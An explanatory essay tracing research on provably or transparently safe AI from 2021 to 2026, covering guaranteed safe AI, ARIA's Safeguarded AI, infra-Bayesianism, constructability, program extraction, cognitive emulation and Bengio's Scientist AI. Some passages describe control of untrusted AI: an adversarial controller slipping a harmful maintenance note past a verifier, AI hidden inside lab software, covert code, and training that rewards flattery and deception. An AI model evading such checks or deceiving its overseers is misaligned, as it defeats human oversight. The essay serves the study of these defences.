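Evidence against trained networks is a reason to look for an alternative, but it doesn't show that one exists. To justify the first-principles strategy, MIRI also needed evidence that people could design a general intelligence by other means before deep learning produced one. Nothing that has since gone wrong with Claude is evidence of that. The most direct evidence is still MIRI's private programme of 2017 to 2020, which failed for reasons that nobody outside MIRI can assess.

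A designed AI might have had some of the same problems. Each of Cyc's 30 million rules was readable, but no one could read them all, and a general intelligence would presumably need more. A designer could at least have found the line that stated the goal. But the proofs about the shutdown button apply to agents whose goals are written out exactly, so finding that line would not have solved the problem of what to write there.

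Deep learning has helped most with the problem on which the alternative was weakest, working out what people want. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan left that calculation as "something complicated", and MIRI's later work never supplied it. Trained networks now approximate what people want, imperfectly but well enough to be useful. Someone who still wanted a transparent AGI could try to extract that knowledge from them, and some later projects hope to do so by rewriting networks as readable programs.

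MIRI could not have known this in 2000, or even in 2013. Its fear of opacity was well founded, and its warning about unintended goals looks better now than it did to many machine learning researchers at the time. But the evidence for how far those fears were justified came from training networks and experimenting on them, which the first-principles strategy had set out to avoid.

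## 2021–2026: Proving limits on what a learned system can do

MIRI wanted to understand the mind it was building. Another group of researchers expected the most capable AI to be a trained network that nobody understood, and tried to prove limits on what it could do. They still wanted proof, as in the first-principles strategy, but they accepted deep learning.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. Its 17 authors included Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They argued that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate holds only while the roads stay the same,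 and people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### What counts as guaranteed safe

Under their definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee. Like the proof about the water tank, the guarantee rests on a world model and a specification, and a *verifier* produces it. The definition asks something of each:

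- The *world model* should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where its makers are unsure it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.
- The *safety specification* should say how much risk is tolerable, ideally after public deliberation.
- The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

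The definition doesn't specify how the AI is built, so the AI can be a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
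| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Whatever tests the developers think of | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A system can mix these. Its makers might describe its sensors very rigorously and the people around it only roughly.

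### A cold store controlled by a neural network

Suppose a hospital keeps vaccines in a cold store, and every ten minutes a neural network decides how much to cool the store. The network has learned to save electricity, and nobody knows how it makes its decisions.

The specification is that the temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C. In the world model, if the temperature is now *T*, then ten minutes later it will be

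*T* + *w* − *u*,

where *u* is the cooling, from 0 to 1 degree, and *w* is the warming from heat that leaks in. The engineers have measured the leak and found that *w* is always between 0.1 and 0.4. The model doesn't say which values in that range are likely.

The verifier works out the highest and lowest temperatures that could follow from the network's choice. It allows the choice only if both are within the limits:

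| Temperature now | Cooling the network chooses | Possible temperatures next | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 to 5.2 | Allow |
| 7.8 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 7.7 | Allow |
| 7.8 | 0.1 | 7.8 to 8.1 | Reject |
| 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 to 2.1 | Reject |

When the verifier rejects the network's choice, a simple backup controller takes over for that step. It cools by 0.4 if the temperature is 5 or more, and otherwise not at all. At 5 or above, the temperature then stays level or falls by up to 0.3. Below 5, it rises by between 0.1 and 0.4. So the backup never takes the store outside its limits, and the verifier blocks any choice by the network that could. If the temperature starts within the limits, it is still within them after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

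The proof does not rely on any property of the network, so even a network trained to spoil the vaccines could not do so through its choice of cooling.

The engineers may not be certain that the leak will stay within the measured range. Suppose the probability that it falls outside is at most *ε* at each step. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the chance of staying safe for *n* steps is then at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A year has 52,560 ten-minute steps, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe for a year is 99.5% if *ε* is 1 in 10 million, but only 59% if *ε* is 1 in 100,000. The engineers have to get *ε* from measurements or judgement, because they can't derive it from the proof.

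Now suppose nobody considered that the door might be left open. On a hot day someone props it open, and the leak rises to 1.2 degrees every ten minutes. Full cooling removes only 1 degree in that time, so the store warms by at least 0.2 degrees every ten minutes, whatever the network or the backup does, and the vaccines spoil. As with the water tank in a storm, the proof is correct but relies on a world model that is wrong.

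Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. If the store is at 5 °C and the network cools by 0.4, the model predicts a temperature between 4.7 and 5.0. If the door is open, the thermometer will show 5.8. The monitor can then sound an alarm and switch to full cooling, which gives the staff 110 minutes to shut the door before the temperature passes 8. But if the store had started at 7.8, the first unexpected reading would be 8.6, which is already too warm.

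A more capable controller could itself bring about an event that the model omits. Suppose the network also writes maintenance notes for the staff, and the model assumes that notes have no effect on the temperature. A note asking someone to prop the door open would pass the verifier. Most of a general AI's output is like these notes, because words, plans and code often take effect through people. The definition calls for a world model that covers all such effects, but it includes no way for designers to find the ones they have missed.

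### The open agency architecture

In late 2022, David Dalrymple, better known by his online name, davidad, sketched a much larger system of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Like MIRI in 2017, he aimed to use an AI to end the period in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with AI, and to leave the harder questions for later. The term "open agency" came from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* recommends dividing planning, decisions, action and auditing among separate roles instead of giving them all to one opaque agent.

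In Davidad's version, some AI services write a world model that people can review. Others help people use the model's terms to express what they want. A training process then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well according to the model, while a verified simulator searches for ways the policy could go wrong. Finally, representatives of the people affected bargain over the candidate policies and decide whether to use one.

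Davidad wanted the model to contain a set of probabilities where the evidence doesn't determine a single one. For example, it might put the chance of a drought between 20% and 50%, and a policy would have to be safe for every probability in that range. He compared this to interval arithmetic. He noted that the same kind of set was central to the result on self-trust that Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had worked out at MIRI's first workshop, so his plan used some of MIRI's mathematics even though it accepted trained networks.

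Davidad wanted a cautious condition that would rule out the worst outcomes and leave everyone at least as well off as before. He was not trying to specify everything people value, as coherent extrapolated volition would have. The plan works only if people can understand a sufficiently detailed world model, such a condition exists, and a computer can check policies against it fast enough. Davidad thought that if any of these assumptions were false, people would find out before they used the system, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

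One commenter restated part of the plan as finding a theorem whose proof would yield a policy for putting two strawberries on a plate and doing nothing else of importance. The commenter objected that finding such a policy is much the same task as building an aligned AGI, and that whatever searches for it will tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. The second objection is Yudkowsky's old one to searching hard for plans that people approve, applied to a formal specification instead of human approval.

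### Chips that demand a proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward the boldest version in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they called proof "the only path to controllable AGI". They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

Their plan extends *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check. A checker for one widely used proof language takes only 300 lines of code.

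Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build such checks into AI chips, drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories. If a terrorist then tried to use an AI to make and spread a virus, the AI would not release the design, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly. They expected that powerful programs in use would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. Instead, trained AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. People, with help from AI, would decide what requirements the code had to meet.

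Davidad, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark met at the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and realised how similar their plans were, which led to their joint definition.

### Does the world fit into a model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that a proof about symbols does not guarantee safety in the world. In 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

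*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the guaranteed safe AI paper's co-authors, argues that a model can be true without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be completely reliable even if nobody can say what the temperature will be. The cold store's engineers likewise predict only the limits of the leak.

This helps only if the limits are narrow enough to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. A reader of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the example of an AI that writes code. If the world model couldn't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden security hole, a cautious verifier would have to reject all code.

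The two sides argued most concretely about DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to require a proof that a sequence is safe. Dickson thought this would mean simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, reached a similar conclusion in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

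The reply was that one could show a virus can't infect people without modelling the whole body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius. This cautious rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

This is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, though the co-author agreed that it is still too hard today. Solving it would also prove less. Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm in other ways, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a cell's own DNA, and a proof about how viruses enter cells would not cover that.

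Hatfield-Dodds argued that the three-part scheme moves the safety problem into the world model, which someone then has to show is accurate, rather than solving it. He would rather spend the time directly on what might go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues had answered that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. That is a real advantage, but making a false assumption explicit doesn't make it less dangerous.

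They also argued that an AI can't be very dangerous unless it can plan reliably, and that if it can plan reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. But this shows only that the AI could have such a model, which may be as opaque as the rest of the AI. The verifier needs a model that people can examine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of research on learned world models, concludes that good predictions don't show that a system is safe either, because an error in its memory or in how it evaluates outcomes can still lead to a dangerous decision.

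### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide what to forbid. Dickson gave the example of misinformation. A rule against false statements would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because it is presented out of context, and nobody can predict where a chatbot's answer will end up. Hatfield-Dodds suggested trying to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous work without blocking valuable research on the same organisms.

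The co-author agreed that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. It suits systems that people already understand scientifically, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can say which conditions are unacceptable without defining harm in general. Together, many such applications might cover a good part of the economy. Choosing projects this way is sensible, but it leaves out the kind of AI that most people now use.

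Wei Dai pressed Omohundro on the same point. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, had proposed formal rules for social institutions as well as machines. Dai replied that cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler properties, and asked why anyone should expect faster progress here. Omohundro answered that society would soon need defences against AI-driven attacks, and that people should start with secure hardware and correct voting software and settle the philosophical questions later. Dai thought this narrower plan was more feasible, but no longer an alternative to a pause.

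### Proving things about large networks

Hatfield-Dodds also considered it hopeless to reason formally about a network's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, so the conclusions would apply to a different system from the one that runs.

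The verifier for the cold store avoids this difficulty by checking the network's choices rather than its weights. This works because each choice is a single number whose effect the engineers can calculate. But if an AI proposes a 10,000-line program, a verifier has to establish what the program will do, which may be as hard as writing it.

A complicated proposal may also contain something its users don't want. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined a tool that hides a small AI inside the software for a malaria laboratory. The co-author's defence is to set only tasks with exactly one correct answer, and to require a proof that it is the only one. The AI can then either give the answer or refuse, so it controls one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, and someone could limit the number of bits allowed. The defence is strong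 where it applies, but few useful tasks have only one correct answer.

Dickson's last objection was that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof. It might contain a faulty part or a backdoor. The co-author proposed cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These would help, but people would still have to inspect the factory, so the proof would remove less of the need for trust than supporters had hoped.

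Hatfield-Dodds supported research on verification but thought its advocates promised too much, and he turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He offered to bet against one of Goldhaber and Omohundro's suggested projects, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. One of the paper's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. He loses if experts have tried to pick the lock and failed by the end of 2027. At those odds, the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of losing is below about 9%. A lock has few parts and a short specification, so if this project fails, more ambitious ones will look doubtful.

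### Safeguarded AI

Davidad got to try the idea with public money when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made him director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024, is due to end in late 2027 and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

The original plan had three areas. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The second would give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to train AI that could use these tools. The third would show that the result worked in places such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Davidad hoped that success would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through after verifying it.

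In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award and moved the money to the tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Davidad's explanation. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills he had planned to pay for. He also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

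ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had designed the physical projects partly to show a safer way of offering AI than an open-ended chat service, assuming that companies might not release highly dangerous models to the public. It now considered that assumption false. Davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann acknowledged that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

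This is a large change of purpose. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI could do. Davidad suggested a verified firewall as the new showpiece. It protects a water system or power grid from attackers, including those who use AI, but leaves the AI itself unchanged. A firewall is also far easier to specify.

The work so far has mostly been preparation. In one project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and began working with companies to test uses. ARIA closed a call for cybersecurity teams in July 2026 but had not announced the winners by the beginning of December. By then it had also opened a rolling call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. These teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break each system.

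### What a proof costs

The most practical argument against formal verification had always been the amount of work it required. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs may use the memory and hardware. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable methods and tools.

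DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software in a programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. Professional attackers tried to break into vehicles that used the software, including a helicopter with a crew, but did not breach the verified parts. However, verifying a small kernel had taken 20 person-years, so hardly anyone had the resources to verify a large system.

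AI may change this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, reports that the success rate of language models trained with feedback from a proof checker rose from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems. Writing software has also become much faster. In May 2026 Ammann cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

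Neither figure measures effort in a way that can be compared with Klein's 20 person-years. A benchmark problem comes with its specification already written, whereas Klein's team had to specify an entire kernel and prove that thousands of lines of code matched. Ammann writes that the effort needed for proof has tended to scale poorly with the size of a system, and that the ability to verify software has not kept up with the speed at which AI writes it. The success of Safeguarded AI now depends on whether large teams of AI agents can close that gap.

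Making proofs easier to find would not answer Dickson's objections, because he had granted that AI would probably help with that. He thought it would be harder to write the model and the specification. Pure mathematics mostly avoids that difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, needs no world model, and its specification takes one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who can read that line knows what a proof of it establishes. The specification of seL4 is much longer, and its proof assumes that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

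Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must check these with particular care. AI can help by drafting a specification and then looking for surprising cases that it allows. However, someone still has to decide whether those cases are acceptable, and Davidad observed that people are poor judges of formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He was encouraged by Google's example, where at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code. But Google's engineers can also run their code and fix what goes wrong, which the makers of a superintelligence might not get the chance to do.

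Work on the world model is further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI should learn the model from experience, build a symbolic version that a verifier can use, and correct it when events don't match. In the cold store, such a system could learn about the door after someone had left it open once and a batch of vaccines had been lost. If the AI is powerful enough to destroy its makers, Yudkowsky's objection applies again, because nobody may be left to correct the model after the first serious mistake.

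## 2022–2026: New designs meant to be understood by their makers

A verifier can check what a neural network proposes without anyone knowing how the network arrived at it. Some researchers still want to understand how an AI reaches its answers, and they differ in how much deep learning they would keep. Vanessa Kosoy and Thane Ruthenis are working on theory that might not need it. Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie would have language models write an AI in ordinary code. Others train a network and then extract a program from it. The start-up Conjecture wanted to use a few trained models as parts of a larger, readable program, while Yoshua Bengio would train the whole system but give it no goals. All these approaches have to compete with systems that keep improving, and MIRI gave up its private programme largely because the work was too slow.

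### Kosoy: hypotheses that leave things out

AIXI works well only if the true world is among its hypotheses, and a real AI can't hold a complete description of a world that includes itself. Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, set out a *learning-theoretic agenda* in 2018 to prove what learning agents can achieve under realistic limits. Its main tool is *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 to handle cases where the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

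An invented example shows the problem. Each morning a program decides what a street trader will sell. Umbrellas earn £100 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, and newspapers earn £60 in any weather. The program starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that it rains on 10% of days and that it rains on 90%. In fact, it rains on half of all days.

Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 9, and each dry day divides them by 9. If 55 of the first 100 days are wet, the odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of a hypothesis that is false. The program stocks umbrellas, predicting £90 a day, but earns about £50. More data won't fix this, because the program will keep switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

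An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. "The chance of rain is always between 40% and 60%" allows every pattern of weather that stays within those limits, including patterns too complicated for the program to describe. The agent judges each action *a* by the worst case the hypothesis allows, and picks the action with the highest value of

min E[earnings | *a*],

where the minimum is over all the probabilities in the set. Umbrellas are worth at least £40 and newspapers £60, so it sells newspapers.

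The hope is that an agent with many such hypotheses, at least one of them true, will eventually do about as well as if it had known the true one from the start. In 2024 Kosoy proved a result of this kind for the simple case of an agent that repeatedly chooses from a set of options. The agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of choices, so its average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

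The guarantee can be too weak to be useful, as with interval arithmetic. If the hypothesis allowed anything from 30% to 95%, the program would still sell newspapers if it rained on 95% of days, missing out on £35 a day.

Kosoy also extended the theory to goals about the world itself, which the diamond problem requires. In that version, a goal refers to the computations that the universe runs, and running another can never make things worse. This makes it hard to specify an AI that cares about suffering.

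Kosoy responds to the criticism that the agenda is impractical by looking for learning algorithms that, unlike logical induction, run in a reasonable time. But a theorem about choosing repeatedly from a set of options is still very far from a system that can read a book. The agenda has produced mathematics, but no AI that could compete with a trained one.

### Ruthenis: a world model without an agent

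In September 2025 Ruthenis proposed building only one part of a mind, its model of the world. The model would have no goals and take no actions. It would have layers, so that someone could read about companies or cells without following every atom. People could consult it for knowledge.

The plan assumes that the world divides up naturally, so a search for the simplest well-organised description of the data would arrive at concepts people recognise. If so, the plan would also solve much of the diamond problem, because people could find the concept "diamond" in the model. MIRI had hoped to find a language of causes and categories that would do this, but never did.

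Ruthenis had earlier given 2030 as a rough deadline for solving alignment, and doubted that language models would lead to AGI. Language models have since progressed enough that it is risky to count on them falling short of it.

### Constructability: an AI written as ordinary code

Gédéon and Segerie, of the French Centre for AI Safety, proposed *constructability* in 2024. The AI starts as a simple program. When it fails at something, a language model writes a change to the code. People and other models review and test the change before adding it to the program. Programmers already work this way, and call such a proposed change a pull request. Gradient descent also corrects an AI failure by failure, but here each correction is code that someone can read and, if necessary, remove.

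Their best precedent was the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020. Its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 over ten major versions, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the standard formula, that 780-point gap means the newer version should score about 99% against the older one.

Chess is a narrow task, and Gédéon and Segerie said they didn't know whether plain code could match even GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But they estimated how long a general program might be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would be 100 million lines long, which is also their figure for Apple's macOS.

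Their own prototype shows that the weak point is writing each concept in ten lines of code. It tried to recognise flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs. Claude helped draw up a chart of which parts make up which wholes, such as petals and a central disk making up a flower head. But one small neural network learned to recognise petals, another learned to recognise disks, and a third learned to combine them; nobody wrote a definition of "petal" in code. The full system was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a single ordinary network with about 1,000 weights. People also had to sort the pieces of each image by hand because the language models were too unreliable at it.

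Gédéon and Segerie expected the method to become practical as language models got better at programming. Models have since become much better at it, so this part of the plan looks stronger than it did in 2024. But a model able to write a general AI would itself be dangerous, and only deep learning can currently produce one. The plan therefore needs an international agreement to keep such models inside laboratories, an arrangement that Gédéon and Segerie admitted seemed very unstable.

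One reader raised the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. Some entries look like honest mistakes, so a reviewer would have to catch every bug to be sure of catching all the malicious code. The reader suggested strict style rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which forbid a function to call itself and require a checkable limit on almost every loop. Such rules would make 14,000 lines much easier to review, but they offer less reassurance for 100 million lines.

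The two authors appealed for money to continue, but no larger version seems to have followed.

### Programs extracted from trained networks

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI relied on finding a method through training and then rewriting it as code. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues tried this with small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory between items. After training the networks, they converted them into Python automatically.

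One network learned to add binary numbers. The researchers first looked for the smallest network that could do this perfectly, and simplified its weights. They recorded the contents of its memory on many examples and found that these formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two binary digits. The software tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters with the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With each cluster labelled, a finite table describes everything the network does, and the software searched for short formulas that reproduce it.

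The result was the method children learn at school. At each position, the program writes 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1, and carries 1 if more than one of them is. Adding 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, goes like this:

| Position, from the right | Digits | Carry coming in | Digit written | Carry going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
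| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 100, which is 4.

The method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of the same tasks, solved 30. All the programs are short, at roughly 10 to 16 lines, but they are not always easy to read. The one that adds up the last six numbers in a list uses six variables and constants such as 295 and 592, because the network had stored the numbers in a roundabout way.

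Michaud and colleagues also proved the adder correct for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, using Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. They had to translate the 11-line program into Dafny and annotate it by hand, which produced a 113-line file. They called the project a modest first attempt and left larger networks for later.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, moved on to transformers, though still small ones that had each learned a single task. They translated each transformer into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, which makes the translation nearly exact. The full translation is useless to a human reader because it spells out every route that information can take through the layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a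 string, it came to 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that made little difference to the output, which left three lines that count the letters and choose the one with the highest count.

The researchers accepted a program if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. To check whether a network had learned a general rule, they trained it on short inputs and tested it on inputs up to about three times as long. They extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some network passed this test, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) on which one passed. They could not extract programs from networks that did badly on the longer inputs.

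This is discouraging for general AI. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because the text it learned from is so varied, although some parts might. A 90% match also means a proof about the program does not apply to the network. To benefit from the proof, people would have to run the program instead, as the MIT team's method intends.

A reader of the constructability proposal had asked for a test on text, perhaps with a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used those stories to study *attention heads* in real language models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the other words. Claude Sonnet 4 received samples of a head's behaviour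 and wrote a Python function to predict it.

To score a function, the researchers divided the overlap between its predicted weights and the real ones by the total area the two cover. If a head gives two words weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the function predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the score is

(0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

They wrote functions for all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150 in total. Replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads with these functions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case. They could replace 30–40% of the heads before scores on question-answering tests dropped.

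The programs are somewhat less successful than these figures suggest. Many of the heads that are easiest to reproduce attend mainly to the first word and contribute little. In one model, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also reproduce only where a head attends. The trained weights still determine what information it passes on, and the rest of the network is unchanged. Hayes and colleagues say that no model's heads are fully characterised, and that a substantial fraction score below 60%.

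Extraction's one advantage in a race is that it starts from trained networks and so benefits when they improve. But each new generation of networks is also larger, and an 11-line adder is very far from a language model.

### Cognitive emulation: as good as people, for the same reasons

Conjecture, led by Connor Leahy, was willing to keep some trained networks as long as it knew where they were in the system. In February 2023 the company announced *Cognitive Emulation* as its main safety plan. It wanted to build systems that imitate the steps of human thought, though not the brain's neurons, and so are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture used the term "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding why. It wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to label each piece that remained. This followed the example of the programming language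 Rust, in which programmers must mark code that escapes the usual memory checks as "unsafe".

The main purpose was to limit the AI to roughly human abilities. Conjecture hoped that the institutions people have long used to keep each other in check would also work on such an AI. Conjecture's test was whether these AIs could replace the people in any scheme without much changing how the scheme behaved. The AIs would then help solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

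Conjecture kept the technical details to itself because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. Its later outline, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, still describes the approach only in general terms. Engineers would train large language models (LLMs) for specific, predictable tasks and build an AI out of components "using LLMs sparingly". They would use it to automate existing work, then move on to harder work.

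One reader of the 2023 post, a chess player, doubted that human thought was readable. Most of this player's skill was an opaque sense of which moves looked good, trained by thousands of puzzles, plus a little calculation. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to work in much the same way. If so, an AI that plays chess for human reasons would also contain a good deal of Magic. Another reader asked what the system would be for. One human-level AI at human speed does what an employee could do, but a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would no longer be human-like in any sense that makes people safe.

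Conjecture conceded that this was a "slower path" to AGI. One commenter guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years and that ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five, so someone would have to arrange a delay. Another would have liked the project much more if it had begun seven years earlier. A third was more hopeful and cited the sequencing of the human genome, in which a rival team with a new technique started about seven years late and finished at around the same time. But that team caught up because its technique was faster, and Conjecture had said that its own was slower.

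*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argues that even a successful new design could cause problems, because its existence alone would encourage others to copy it, and they might leave out whatever made it safe.

By the end of 2024 the plan had become a way of writing software. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) described the aim as making computers carry out the kind of instructions an employer might write down for an intern. They compared AI development to work on Oracle's database, where a former employee said that nobody understands the millions of lines of code and that each change sets off millions of tests. They thought AI was worse, because Oracle can at least test one part of its code at a time.

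Conjecture's product was a programming tool called *Tactics*. The company called it the foundation of cognitive emulation and sought partners for it. The three latest articles on Conjecture's home page date from December 2024, and two of them teach readers to make small games and web apps with the tool. Conjecture has not publicly shown anything closer to the original plan.

### Scientist AI: a predictor with no goals

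Bengio's proposal keeps the most deep learning. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported the June 2025 launch of his nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build a *Scientist AI*, a trained system that would estimate how likely things are and take no actions of its own. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

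Bengio is trying to avoid two habits that he thinks ordinary training creates. A language model first learns to imitate people, who have goals. It then learns to produce answers that earn approval, which rewards flattery and perhaps deception. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, makes the safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the case rests on two changes to training.

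One is to label human text as something that people said. Suppose a bridge's owner announces that it is safe. A system that imitates people may learn to repeat this. The Scientist AI should instead ask what would explain the announcement. To take invented numbers, suppose that 90% of such bridges are safe, that owners of safe bridges call them safe 99% of the time, and that owners of unsafe ones do so 80% of the time. The chance that this one is safe is then

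(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 92%,

so the announcement is worth very little.

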